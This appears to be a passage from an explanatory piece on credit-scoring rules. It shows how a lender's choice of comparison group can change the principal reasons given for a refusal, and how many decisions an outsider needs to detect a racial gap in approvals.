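The commentary also gives lenders a choice of methods for identifying the principal reasons in a scoring system. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The choice can change the order of the reasons:

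| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on income and 10 on time in the job, so income comes first. Compared with those who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 12 on time in the job, so time in the job comes first. The lender could honestly and lawfully give either answer. With ten factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which ones appear on a short list. Bordt and colleagues describe a similar choice of comparison data, although a points table gives the lender much less freedom than a complex model, because anyone with access to the table can check the subtraction.

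American applicants rarely have that access. Bank supervisors can examine the model, and a court can order a lender to disclose it in a lawsuit. Testing outcomes for racial gaps is harder. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so examiners often have to estimate race from names and addresses.

### How many decisions an outsider needs

Laws in both places give the explanation to the applicant, who sees only one decision. She may be able to expose a false reason if she knows something the lender does not expect her to know, as some of the German bank's customers did. But she cannot detect a proxy from one decision, because a proxy shows up only when someone compares many people.

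The number of applicants required depends on the size of the gap. The difference between Bank B's approval rates of 95% and 55% would be detectable in a sample of a few dozen applicants. If the rates were 60% and 55%, an examiner would need about 1,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A bank has that many records, and a regulator can demand them. Bordt and colleagues mention that applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations. A consumer organisation could collect these, but people who have just been refused a loan are more likely to contribute than people who got one, which would distort the comparison.
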